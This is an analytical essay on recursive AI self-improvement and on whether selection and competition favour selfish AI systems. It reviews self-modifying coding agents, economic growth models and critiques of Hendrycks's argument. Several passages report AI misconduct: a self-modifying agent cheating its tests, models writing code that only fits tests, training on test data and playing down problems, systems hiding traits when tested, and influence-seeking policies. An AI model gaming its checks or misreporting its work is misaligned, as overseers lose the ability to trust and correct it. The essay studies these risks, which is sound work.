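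A model therefore helped to build its successors, with a small measured gain. A 100-day training run would finish one day sooner, and the resulting model would be no more capable unless the company used the saved time to train it further. The problem also suited the method, since a computer can automatically check that a multiplication routine gives the right answers and measure its speed. Other problems need far more human preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which goals and constraints would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

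### Later self-modifying agents

The DGM has had many successors, some of which choose parents differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, surveyed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), favours agents whose descendants do well over agents that score well themselves. Descendants' performance is closer to fitness in the evolutionary sense than an agent's own score is.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of that year's strongest results. In the DGM, each edit usually starts from one failed task. The newer system also lets an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. In the second case, the agent identifies what the other did differently and writes its own version rather than copying the code. A useful trait can therefore pass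 between lineages as well as from parent to offspring, and presumably a harmful one could too.

With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. When Liu and colleagues moved the finished scaffold to a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the DGM's, because the starting agent was already far better than the best agent the DGM found.

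In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed another fixed part of the DGM. The original always proposes improvements using the same hand-designed procedure, which suits coding but little else. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. This brought no clear advantage over the DGM on Polyglot. When the task was predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, the hyperagents' score on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%, while the original DGM's median stayed at 0. The first agent scored 0 only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from correcting the format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

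### Why improving the scaffold has limits

A scaffold helps a model use the abilities it has. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time. A scaffold that lets it try five times, and can recognise a correct answer, will succeed about 83% of the time if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7^5). Each further attempt adds less, and extra attempts add nothing if the model never solves the task.

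The scaffold that the DGM developed on SWE-bench scored 33% with o3-mini, 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its score depended heavily on the model. The improvements also shrank during the run. In He's reanalysis, the average effect of an edit fell by about two points every ten generations.

He also ran a small experiment in which a language model repeatedly revised its own written instructions. When He planted a harmful rule in the instructions, three different revision methods all removed it, and accuracy on new questions rose by 13 to 15 points. Without a planted fault, eight rounds of revision changed average accuracy by less than one point. Scaffold improvement may often work like this, with large gains while there is something wrong to fix and small ones afterwards.

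It is hard to say how high the limit is. About 17% of the failures in the DGM's main SWE-bench run showed an obvious scaffold problem, such as submitting no solution, but better tools might have prevented others too. The jump to 93.3% on Polyglot suggests a good scaffold can get much more out of a fixed model than the DGM did, but a score that high leaves little room to measure any further improvement.

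### Carrying the loop into the weights

To get past the limit, a system would have to improve the model itself. An agent would edit the training code or data, train and test a new model, and use it as the basis for the next round. Zhang and colleagues envisage this for the DGM but leave it for future work because of the computing power and added complexity involved.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. The DGM could make 80 attempts, about half of which failed to produce a working agent, because testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost only about $350. Full training runs of a leading model cost too much to repeat that often with so many failures. It is cheaper to adjust an existing model slightly, or to try ideas on small models and use the best ideas on a large one. But what works on a small model may not work on a large one, as Anthropic found with its agents' research on supervision.

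The tests would also have to cover much more. A coding benchmark may be enough to judge a coding agent, but a new model can differ from the old one in any of its behaviour, including behaviour that no test in the loop measures.

Changes to a model's weights are also much harder to inspect than changes to code. The researchers could catch the DGM's cheating agent by reading a few changed lines, but a training run alters billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Developers would have to find a similar fault in a new model mainly by testing its behaviour. Those tests could miss it, since the cheating agent had a perfect score on its test.

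## Whether the feedback from AI research to better AI sustains itself

When AI speeds up the work of building AI, better models arrive sooner and can speed up the work again. Good expected this feedback to lead "unquestionably" to an intelligence explosion, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it may fade if new ideas become harder to find, or if something other than research labour holds progress back. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster even when outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stop growing. It uses "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability would become infinite in a finite time.

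### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose building a model takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster but can't help with the rest. The 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the whole job takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed a factor of 5.

Anthropic expects progress to compound even if people keep choosing the research directions, which it treats as only a few per cent of the work. If that share were 5%, research could become at most 20 times faster, however quickly AI did the rest. For the pace to keep rising, the human share would have to keep shrinking, or AI would have to make people faster at choosing directions too.

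Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them also depend on whether they are estimating speed or value. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that when help is easy to get, people use it on tasks that matter less. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, estimates a somewhat larger gain for Anthropic. He argues that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher there achieves, based on the eightfold rise in merged code and standard economic assumptions.

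A company that becomes 3.6 times faster and then stays at that speed has made a one-off gain. Acceleration continues only if each new model raises the pace again by enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements.

### The growth model

Economists describe this feedback with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. When the model is applied to AI, A stands for how efficiently the software uses computing power. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing, A has doubled. By one measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because matching the language model GPT-2 on its original training task now takes 700 times less training.

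The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β, where R is research effort. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a fixed team can achieve by about 1.4 (2^0.5).

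Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
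|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) | 3.7 years | 15 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 4 years |

The sign of λ−β decides the outcome because each doubling both increases the research the software can do and uses up the easier ideas. If λ is larger than β, the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, although the software keeps improving. If the two are equal, growth is steady.

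In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into about seven and a half years. That is physically impossible, so some limit outside the equation, such as the minimum computing a task requires, must eventually end the acceleration. The first three doublings would take 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months, which nobody could distinguish from steady growth with current measurements.

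### Estimating the strength of the loop

Nobody observes λ and β directly, but past growth gives their ratio. If A has grown at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies and computing power for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1, on the border between acceleration and fading.

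Whether the feedback sustains itself depends partly on how much of the research AI does. Existing ideas don't seem to speed up the search for new ones enough to sustain acceleration on their own. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies for the same conclusion about software and AI algorithms, one of which is a 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought. Any self-sustaining acceleration would have to come from AI's contribution to research.

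To allow for partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the ratio λ/β by two more numbers. The first is how much a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rises as software improves, and the second is how much each extra point on that index raises research productivity. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

One estimate from Epoch's data is that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. If an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as many, each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the feedback to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

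The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. At the time of that release, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's researchers later reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% a point over the 16 points. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Staff claimed a twelvefold gain in October, but that was for a newer internal model, which presumably scores higher and so would need a larger gain to reach 15% a point.

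The result depends heavily on every number used. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, one of several inputs to research. If the true gain were between 1.4 and 2 times, as in METR's survey, each point would add only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be roughly three to seven times stronger to sustain itself. But if algorithmic progress were tenfold a year, as one 2026 estimate has it, instead of threefold, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster now, which would lower the estimated returns and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

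Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. METR's survey results point in the same direction, since respondents put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The calculation is most useful for identifying which measurement matters, namely how much each new model adds to research productivity. AI companies could publish this, but so far they have released little that fits the formula.

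### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection to the growth model is that it lets research labour grow while computing power stays fixed. Researchers have to train models to test an idea for a better training method, so if a company had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, they would wait a very long time to run their experiments. Experiments already use most of the computing. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to training that never directly produced a public model.

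How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for computing. Clever researchers can choose better experiments, run smaller ones and catch bugs before a run begins. If progress were proportional to the square root of labour times computing, 100 times as much labour with the same computing would make it 10 times faster. If each step forward needed a fixed amount of computing, extra labour would add nothing once all the chips were busy. In the growth model, a bottleneck like this makes λ fall as AI labour grows, so the loop could accelerate at first and fade later.

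Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, tried in 2025 to measure the substitution between labour and computing from changes in their relative prices. The later paper calls their findings inconclusive. Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments remain informative, better algorithms reduce the computing that every experiment needs, which eases the bottleneck. If researchers have to test ideas near full scale, experiments need more computing with each generation of models.

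Some evidence supports the less favourable possibility. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pre-training efficiency had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some improvements may therefore appear only in large training runs, so finding more of them could require ever more computing power.

By contrast, METR recently looked inside Anthropic and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR has no confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic's redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out.

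A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen research teams extra labour or computing and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive. They suggest, as a cheap substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

In practice, the supply of chips isn't fixed either. Their total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in money that buys more chips. This second loop, through revenue and investment, could keep progress accelerating after the purely software loop has faded. It is slower because it requires building chips, power supplies and data centres, and people can block that construction. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

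### Progress in some skills and not others

AI may also improve only part of what goes into a model. Suppose the computing needed for training is the sum of two parts, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. As that part shrinks, the other makes up almost all of the computing and progress stalls, just as the job with 20 days of unassisted work could never take less than 20 days. Some kinds of improvement also run out. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that ends when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

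AI is expected to help most where results are easy to check. This could produce systems that improve quickly at optimising code and much more slowly at messier work. AI companies may be making that outcome more likely. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes how the industry has moved from seeking general intelligence to targeting coding and AI research. Reed calls the idea that general superintelligence would arrive soon after the automation of AI research "almost the default story of AI progress". The growth model doesn't imply this, because it requires feedback only from the skills useful for AI research.

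Data might be one reason for the gap. If most algorithmic progress consists of better data, as Beren Millidge argued in 2025, a model's progress in a field depends on someone finding or making good training material for that field. Better filtering of existing text probably gives a one-time gain. However, AI systems could design new tasks for reinforcement learning, and developers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

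The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI research differs much from the fields where AI has advanced fastest. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he compares it to mathematics, where current systems have found many fairly easy results by being extraordinarily persistent. If much of AI research is like this, AI could speed it up a great deal without having brilliant ideas. The comparison is weaker for testing, because checking a new training method may take thousands of chips, while checking a formal proof takes little computation.

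### The measured pace

Anthropic has committed to a test of whether AI is speeding up its progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold, which is set in the July 2026 version of the company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or another input.

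In September, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, which left open whether it had met the threshold. By early November, the company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR then published its estimate of roughly 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but the range leaves it uncertain. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that it understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has promised its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

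Passing the test would show that AI had doubled the pace of progress, but not that the pace will double again. A company that has just automated a large part of its coding could pass and then stay at its new speed for years, and the first few months would look the same as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra's article warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The case for compounding would be much stronger if Anthropic's pace reached three or four times the old rate without faster growth in staff or chips.

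Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of capability, starting when reasoning models appeared. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Over the same few months, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power to produce answers. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The new way of training seems enough to explain this pattern without any contribution from AI systems doing research.

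Since then, the scores of publicly released models on Epoch's index have risen fairly steadily, with the possible exception of Mythos. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single model and its score might have reflected an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later ruled out this explanation for Anthropic's acceleration.

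The index could also hold steady even if AI were doing a great deal of the research. In the growth model, progress slows as ideas get harder to find unless research effort keeps growing, so AI's help may be what keeps the pace constant. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

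The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This range overlaps with the shortfall that Cunningham's formula gives for the more modest productivity gains in METR's survey. Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks from January to July 2026. The company's agents succeeded without human intervention on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their success rate fell to 80% at roughly 15 minutes. On METR's standard coding tasks, Mythos Preview reached 80% at three hours. From public capability scores, Naam would expect about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length in OpenAI's records.

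The comparison is rough, as Naam admits, because the tasks differ. A researcher may also step in because the goal has changed or to save time, and the record would look much the same as if the agent had got stuck. Still, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as a stand-in for research. It is good evidence that AI can't yet run the whole cycle without people, but weaker evidence against acceleration, since METR attributes most of the present speed-up at Anthropic to AI working as an assistant, with people stepping in constantly.

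Forecasters thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system might still bring little acceleration if it had to wait for chips.

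### Selection without an explosion

If the feedback weakened over time, a sudden jump in capability would be much less likely, but this would do much less to prevent selection. Selection happens whenever developers or programs replace some systems with variants of others, even if the replacements are no better.

The trait in the earlier example needed about 50 generations to spread from 1% of a population to half of it. If each generation lasted until the software level doubled, 50 generations would take about seven years in the table's accelerating loop and about 70,000 years in the fading one. But a generation doesn't require a doubling, and if each one is an overnight change to a scaffold, 50 of them take less than two months in either loop.

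The growth rate is also a poor guide to who chooses among candidate systems. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish whether AI could do the research as well and as cheaply as people from whether companies let it, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the work. A company making slow progress might choose its next coding agent entirely by an automatic test, while a faster competitor has people examine every candidate. The slower company would be more exposed to selection for whatever the test happens to reward.

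The parts of AI research that speed up first are also likely to be the easiest to run without human involvement. A program can measure whether new code runs faster, so it can test and replace many variants between human reviews. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent arose in this kind of automated loop, after only two modifications. By contrast, testing a new model architecture may require a large training run, so a company can try only a few, and people have time to examine each one closely.

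## The argument that competition will favour selfish AIs

People can reject an AI system that behaves badly if they have time to examine it and can afford to do without it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to deprive them of both. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI systems.
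2. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection strong, perhaps strong enough to overcome safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the processes that produce altruism in nature won't protect people from AIs.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks words the second premise cautiously, saying that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development". He is more confident in his conclusion that selfish AIs are likely. That confidence is justified only if there is good evidence that selection will be strong.

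### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes, and because several different systems together tend to make better decisions than one. He expects AIs to inherit traits, which he calls retention, because developers adapt older models and imitate their competitors. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses an earlier architecture and data. AIs will differ in fitness because people copy and improve the products that sell. For example, after users abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer, Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

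This premise is hard to dispute, but little follows from it alone. Hendrycks says that languages, legal systems and car designs meet the same conditions. He considers AIs more dangerous because they can act on the world and may eventually manage without people. In slides for a course on machine-learning safety, he counts it as a strength of the argument that some selection is certain and only its intensity is in question. But selection that is certain to occur can still be too weak to matter.

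Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average into two parts. One comes from some variants leaving more descendants than others, and the other from descendants differing systematically from their parents. Suppose half the AIs in a population mislead their overseers 20% of the time, while the other half do so 40% of the time and leave 20% more descendants. Selection alone raises the average from 30% to about 30.9% in one generation. If safety training also makes each new system mislead its overseers one percentage point less often than its parent did, the average instead falls to 29.9%.

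Hendrycks's appendix lists more precise conditions for selection to change a trait, and one is that nothing pushes the trait in a particular direction between generations. Developers intend safety training to push traits in this way. So the argument holds only if competition weakens the training or AIs learn to hide a harmful trait instead of losing it, both of which Hendrycks expects.

### How competition could make selection strong

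In Hendrycks's hypothetical account, companies first check an AI's work carefully. After months without a mistake, they drop the checks to save money. They then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to do this loses business to those that do, so even a cautious manager may adopt these practices.

Governments could face even more pressure. Hendrycks imagines leaders at war who believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, while refusing means certain defeat. They may take the risk even though losing control could kill everyone.

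His historical evidence is that AI developers have repeatedly given up safety properties to get better performance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and people couldn't inspect its reasoning in the same way. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers hadn't predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

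This is reasonable evidence that developers will accept systems they understand less well if the results are better. It is much weaker evidence that the systems become selfish, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what people want.

Hendrycks also writes that AIs could eventually modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion would mean one every two and a half seconds. Changes to a scaffold or a set of instructions could perhaps come that fast, but full training runs can't at present. Selection also needs time for differences between variants to affect how many copies each one leaves. If a trait helps an AI spread only when a company renews its contract at the end of the year, a thousand changes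 an hour won't speed up selection for that trait.

### Agents told not to get caught

Hendrycks gives an example of how competition might favour a harmful trait. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The two agents may behave identically nearly all the time. But when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, only the second agent can do it, so it earns more and other companies copy it.

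The size of this advantage depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule earns $1 million and the fine is $5 million, the second agent gains on average only when its chance of getting caught is below 20%. With better detection or a larger fine, the same instruction would lose money. The example therefore supports selection for lawbreaking only where enforcement is weak.

Poor detection also makes harmful traits hard to remove. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, because many people with these tendencies behave well when they might get caught. Volkswagen similarly installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. If an AI can tell when people are testing it, a test will remove systems that misbehave openly and leave those that misbehave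 only afterwards.

### Christiano's version

This problem could arise within a single training run, without any rivalry between companies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described how in *What failure looks like* (2019), four years before Hendrycks's paper. In his account, training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. One policy might try to do what the developers want. Another might seek influence and understand that a high score is the way to get it. Both would score well, so the developers couldn't tell them apart by score.

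Christiano doesn't know how often training would find an influence-seeking policy. He worries because many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is much more specific. He is partly reassured that training gradually modifies policies that already work, so it might find one that does roughly the right thing before any influence-seeking policy is sophisticated enough to score well. But that early policy probably wouldn't understand the goal perfectly, and making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as slightly improving its understanding. He concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible if developers do nothing special to prevent it. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if they made a serious effort.

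Once influence-seeking AIs are in use, giving more responsibility to AIs that seem trustworthy rewards them for appearing trustworthy, whether or not they are. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking AIs to an immune system, which works only while it can recognise what it is fighting. If AIs became too sophisticated for people to check, other AIs would have to check them, and training could have made those AIs seek influence too.

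Hendrycks's argument depends on a population of AIs that leave descendants and on companies being under pressure to cut corners. Christiano's depends on neither, but it requires more of the AI, which must understand its situation well enough to behave well as a means to some other goal.

AI systems already show what look like early signs of this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely write code that passes only the specific tests, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well. It argues that this behaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. But a model can write code to fit the tests out of habit, without caring whether developers keep the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classes such habits as reward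 hacking, and reserves the name "deployment influence seeker" for an AI that wants developers to select it even if this means giving up reward. That motive is much closer to what Christiano described, and cheating on tests is only weak evidence for it.

### Why altruism might not protect people

Natural selection doesn't always produce selfish animals. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a colony. Hendrycks considers four explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of them would make AIs kind to people.

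Kin selection favours helping relatives because they tend to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it does so when relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling when the benefit is more than twice the cost. Two copies of the same AI would have a relatedness of about 1, so selection would favour helping each other whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. The relatedness between an AI and a person is close to zero, so this process would make AIs favour one another over people. Hendrycks states the condition the wrong way round in his paper, but his conclusion follows from the correct rule.

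Reciprocity rewards helping those who may help in return, or whose good opinion brings help from others. Hendrycks argues that it would lead AIs to cooperate with people only while people had something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and far more capable AIs might have as little reason to cooperate with people. But people have a lot to offer as long as they own the chips, pay for the electricity and decide which models to run. Reciprocity would fail only after they had lost most of that control, so its failure can't explain the loss.

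Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. Hendrycks expects groups made up only of AIs to outcompete groups that also include people, once people no longer contribute anything useful. He adds that cooperation within a group often comes with hostility towards outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees. The argument is weaker while the competing groups are companies, because a company whose AIs cheat it may lose to one whose AIs are honest. Competition between companies could therefore favour AIs that behave well, at least towards the companies that own them.

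Finally, more intelligent AIs might reason their way to morality. Hendrycks points out that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, AIs can discover them by reasoning, following them is good for people, and AIs do follow them. Any of these conditions could fail. A utilitarian AI, which tries to maximise total wellbeing, might conclude that digital minds would get more pleasure from the same resources and replace people with them. An AI might also know what is right and do something else, as people often do.

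Hendrycks puts more hope in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions. But even if he is right about all four explanations, it doesn't follow that selection favours harming people. In biology, altruism means helping another in a way that makes the helper spread less. If people copy the AIs that help them, an AI spreads by helping, so its help doesn't require altruism in this sense.

### People choose which AIs spread

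The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He argued that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. People already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few want a ruthless assistant. He also suggested treating AIs like employees, whose contracts reward good work. People would stop investing in AIs that did no work. Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't put these two assumptions into a formal model, as biologists and economists routinely do, before publicly giving a probability of doom above 80%.

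The request was fair, because a verbal argument can identify pressures towards selfishness and towards pleasing people but can't establish which is stronger. Cowen's assumptions are still compatible with Hendrycks's worry. An AI can please people by only appearing useful, for instance by telling them what they want to hear, and a contract can reward good work only if someone can recognise it.

Hendrycks's appendix gives several objections to the idea that people can breed good behaviour into AIs through artificial selection. AIs that recognise tests can hide their selfish traits, and a badly designed objective can reward the wrong behaviour. A careful developer may make an unselfish AI and then lose to a competitor whose AI is more selfish and more effective. It may also be too late to remove a trait once people depend on the AIs that have it. He compares removing it at that point to shutting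 down the internet to rebuild it more securely.

His most ambitious answer is that distinguishing artificial from natural selection is not useful here. A company that must stay competitive chooses the AI that will keep it in business, rather than the one its managers would ideally like. Hendrycks therefore says that one can easily interpret the choice as natural selection, and that on this view nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds this way.

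This makes the second premise much easier to defend but the third harder. Hendrycks's evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes largely from wild animals, such as lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. Nobody chose those animals for their usefulness. If natural selection also includes a company choosing the coding agent that makes the fewest mistakes, then much of it favours usefulness, and we can learn little about the result from lions and cuckoos. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks conflates different definitions of natural selection, and they compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Hendrycks can still argue that companies under pressure will choose harmful AIs, but he would need evidence about companies.

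### A market in which machines build machines

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes have built a model of roughly the kind Cowen wanted. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an economy in which companies buy machines. Each machine's software divides its output between goods for people and new machines with the same software. Small errors occasionally change the division. A machine that puts slightly more of its output into new machines makes more copies of itself and slightly fewer goods.

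If buyers can read the software, the self-promoting machines sell for less, companies use fewer of them, and they eventually disappear. This benchmark case supports Cowen, since people's ordinary choices are enough to keep the machines useful.

The result changes completely if buyers can judge a machine only by an imperfect signal of how much it produces. A machine with a very small error looks almost the same as a good one, so its price hardly falls. Making the error smaller reduces the extra copies it produces and the drop in price, but the drop in price shrinks faster. A small enough error therefore spreads however accurate the signal is. In the only stable outcome, machines build only more machines and people consume nothing.

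The model shows that sensible, profit-seeking buyers may not be enough to prevent harmful selection. Its extreme outcome depends on people reacting only through prices. If companies regularly reinstalled an approved version of the software, for example, small errors couldn't build up over many generations. The model also doesn't show how soon the economy would reach that outcome. The errors that the market is least likely to eliminate have the smallest advantages, so they would take a great many generations to spread.

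### What training selects

Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of technology, objects that Hendrycks's comparison with animals is wrong about what developers select. Evolution selects whole organisms by whether they survive and reproduce. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) argues that AI development selects parameters (a model's weights), architectures, training procedures and data by how well they perform useful tasks, and that a system's own survival is not part of the objective.

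He also points to other differences. An animal that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations, whereas each intermediate version of a model in training helps determine the next, even if it performs badly. Researchers can copy a good idea from an unrelated system, which animals can't do. One AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a task and then stop, so it can be unclear which entity would be trying to survive.

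Drexler is right that training doesn't require a system to care about its own survival. But his point does little to rebut Christiano's argument, which is about the parameters that training selects. It also leaves out what happens later, when a company decides which finished model to keep, develop further and run on millions of machines. A model that makes itself hard to replace has an advantage at that stage, whatever its training objective was.

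Drexler says he can answer the claim that all sufficiently capable AIs become dangerous just by showing that some designs stay under control. That would be enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't settle Hendrycks's claim about which AIs will win a competition. Even if a safe design exists, companies might choose a less safe one that makes more money.

Drexler and Hendrycks agree more about the practical danger than their language suggests. Drexler accepts that AIs can pursue goals and can learn to seek power from the human writing they are trained on. He worries most that selection will produce systems extremely good at giving people what they seem to want, with effects like those of social media designed to hold attention. Hendrycks also worries about AIs that are addictive, flattering or hard to give up. He calls that behaviour selfish, whereas Drexler sees it as systems doing what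 people selected them to do.

### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks mostly uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense. An AI can behave this way without intending to, or even knowing what a person is. A worker bee that dies defending its hive is altruistic as an individual, but its behaviour is selfish in this sense because it helps spread the information it shares with its relatives. By the same standard, Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it takes over someone's job, or if it helps people build better models that happen to be harder to understand.

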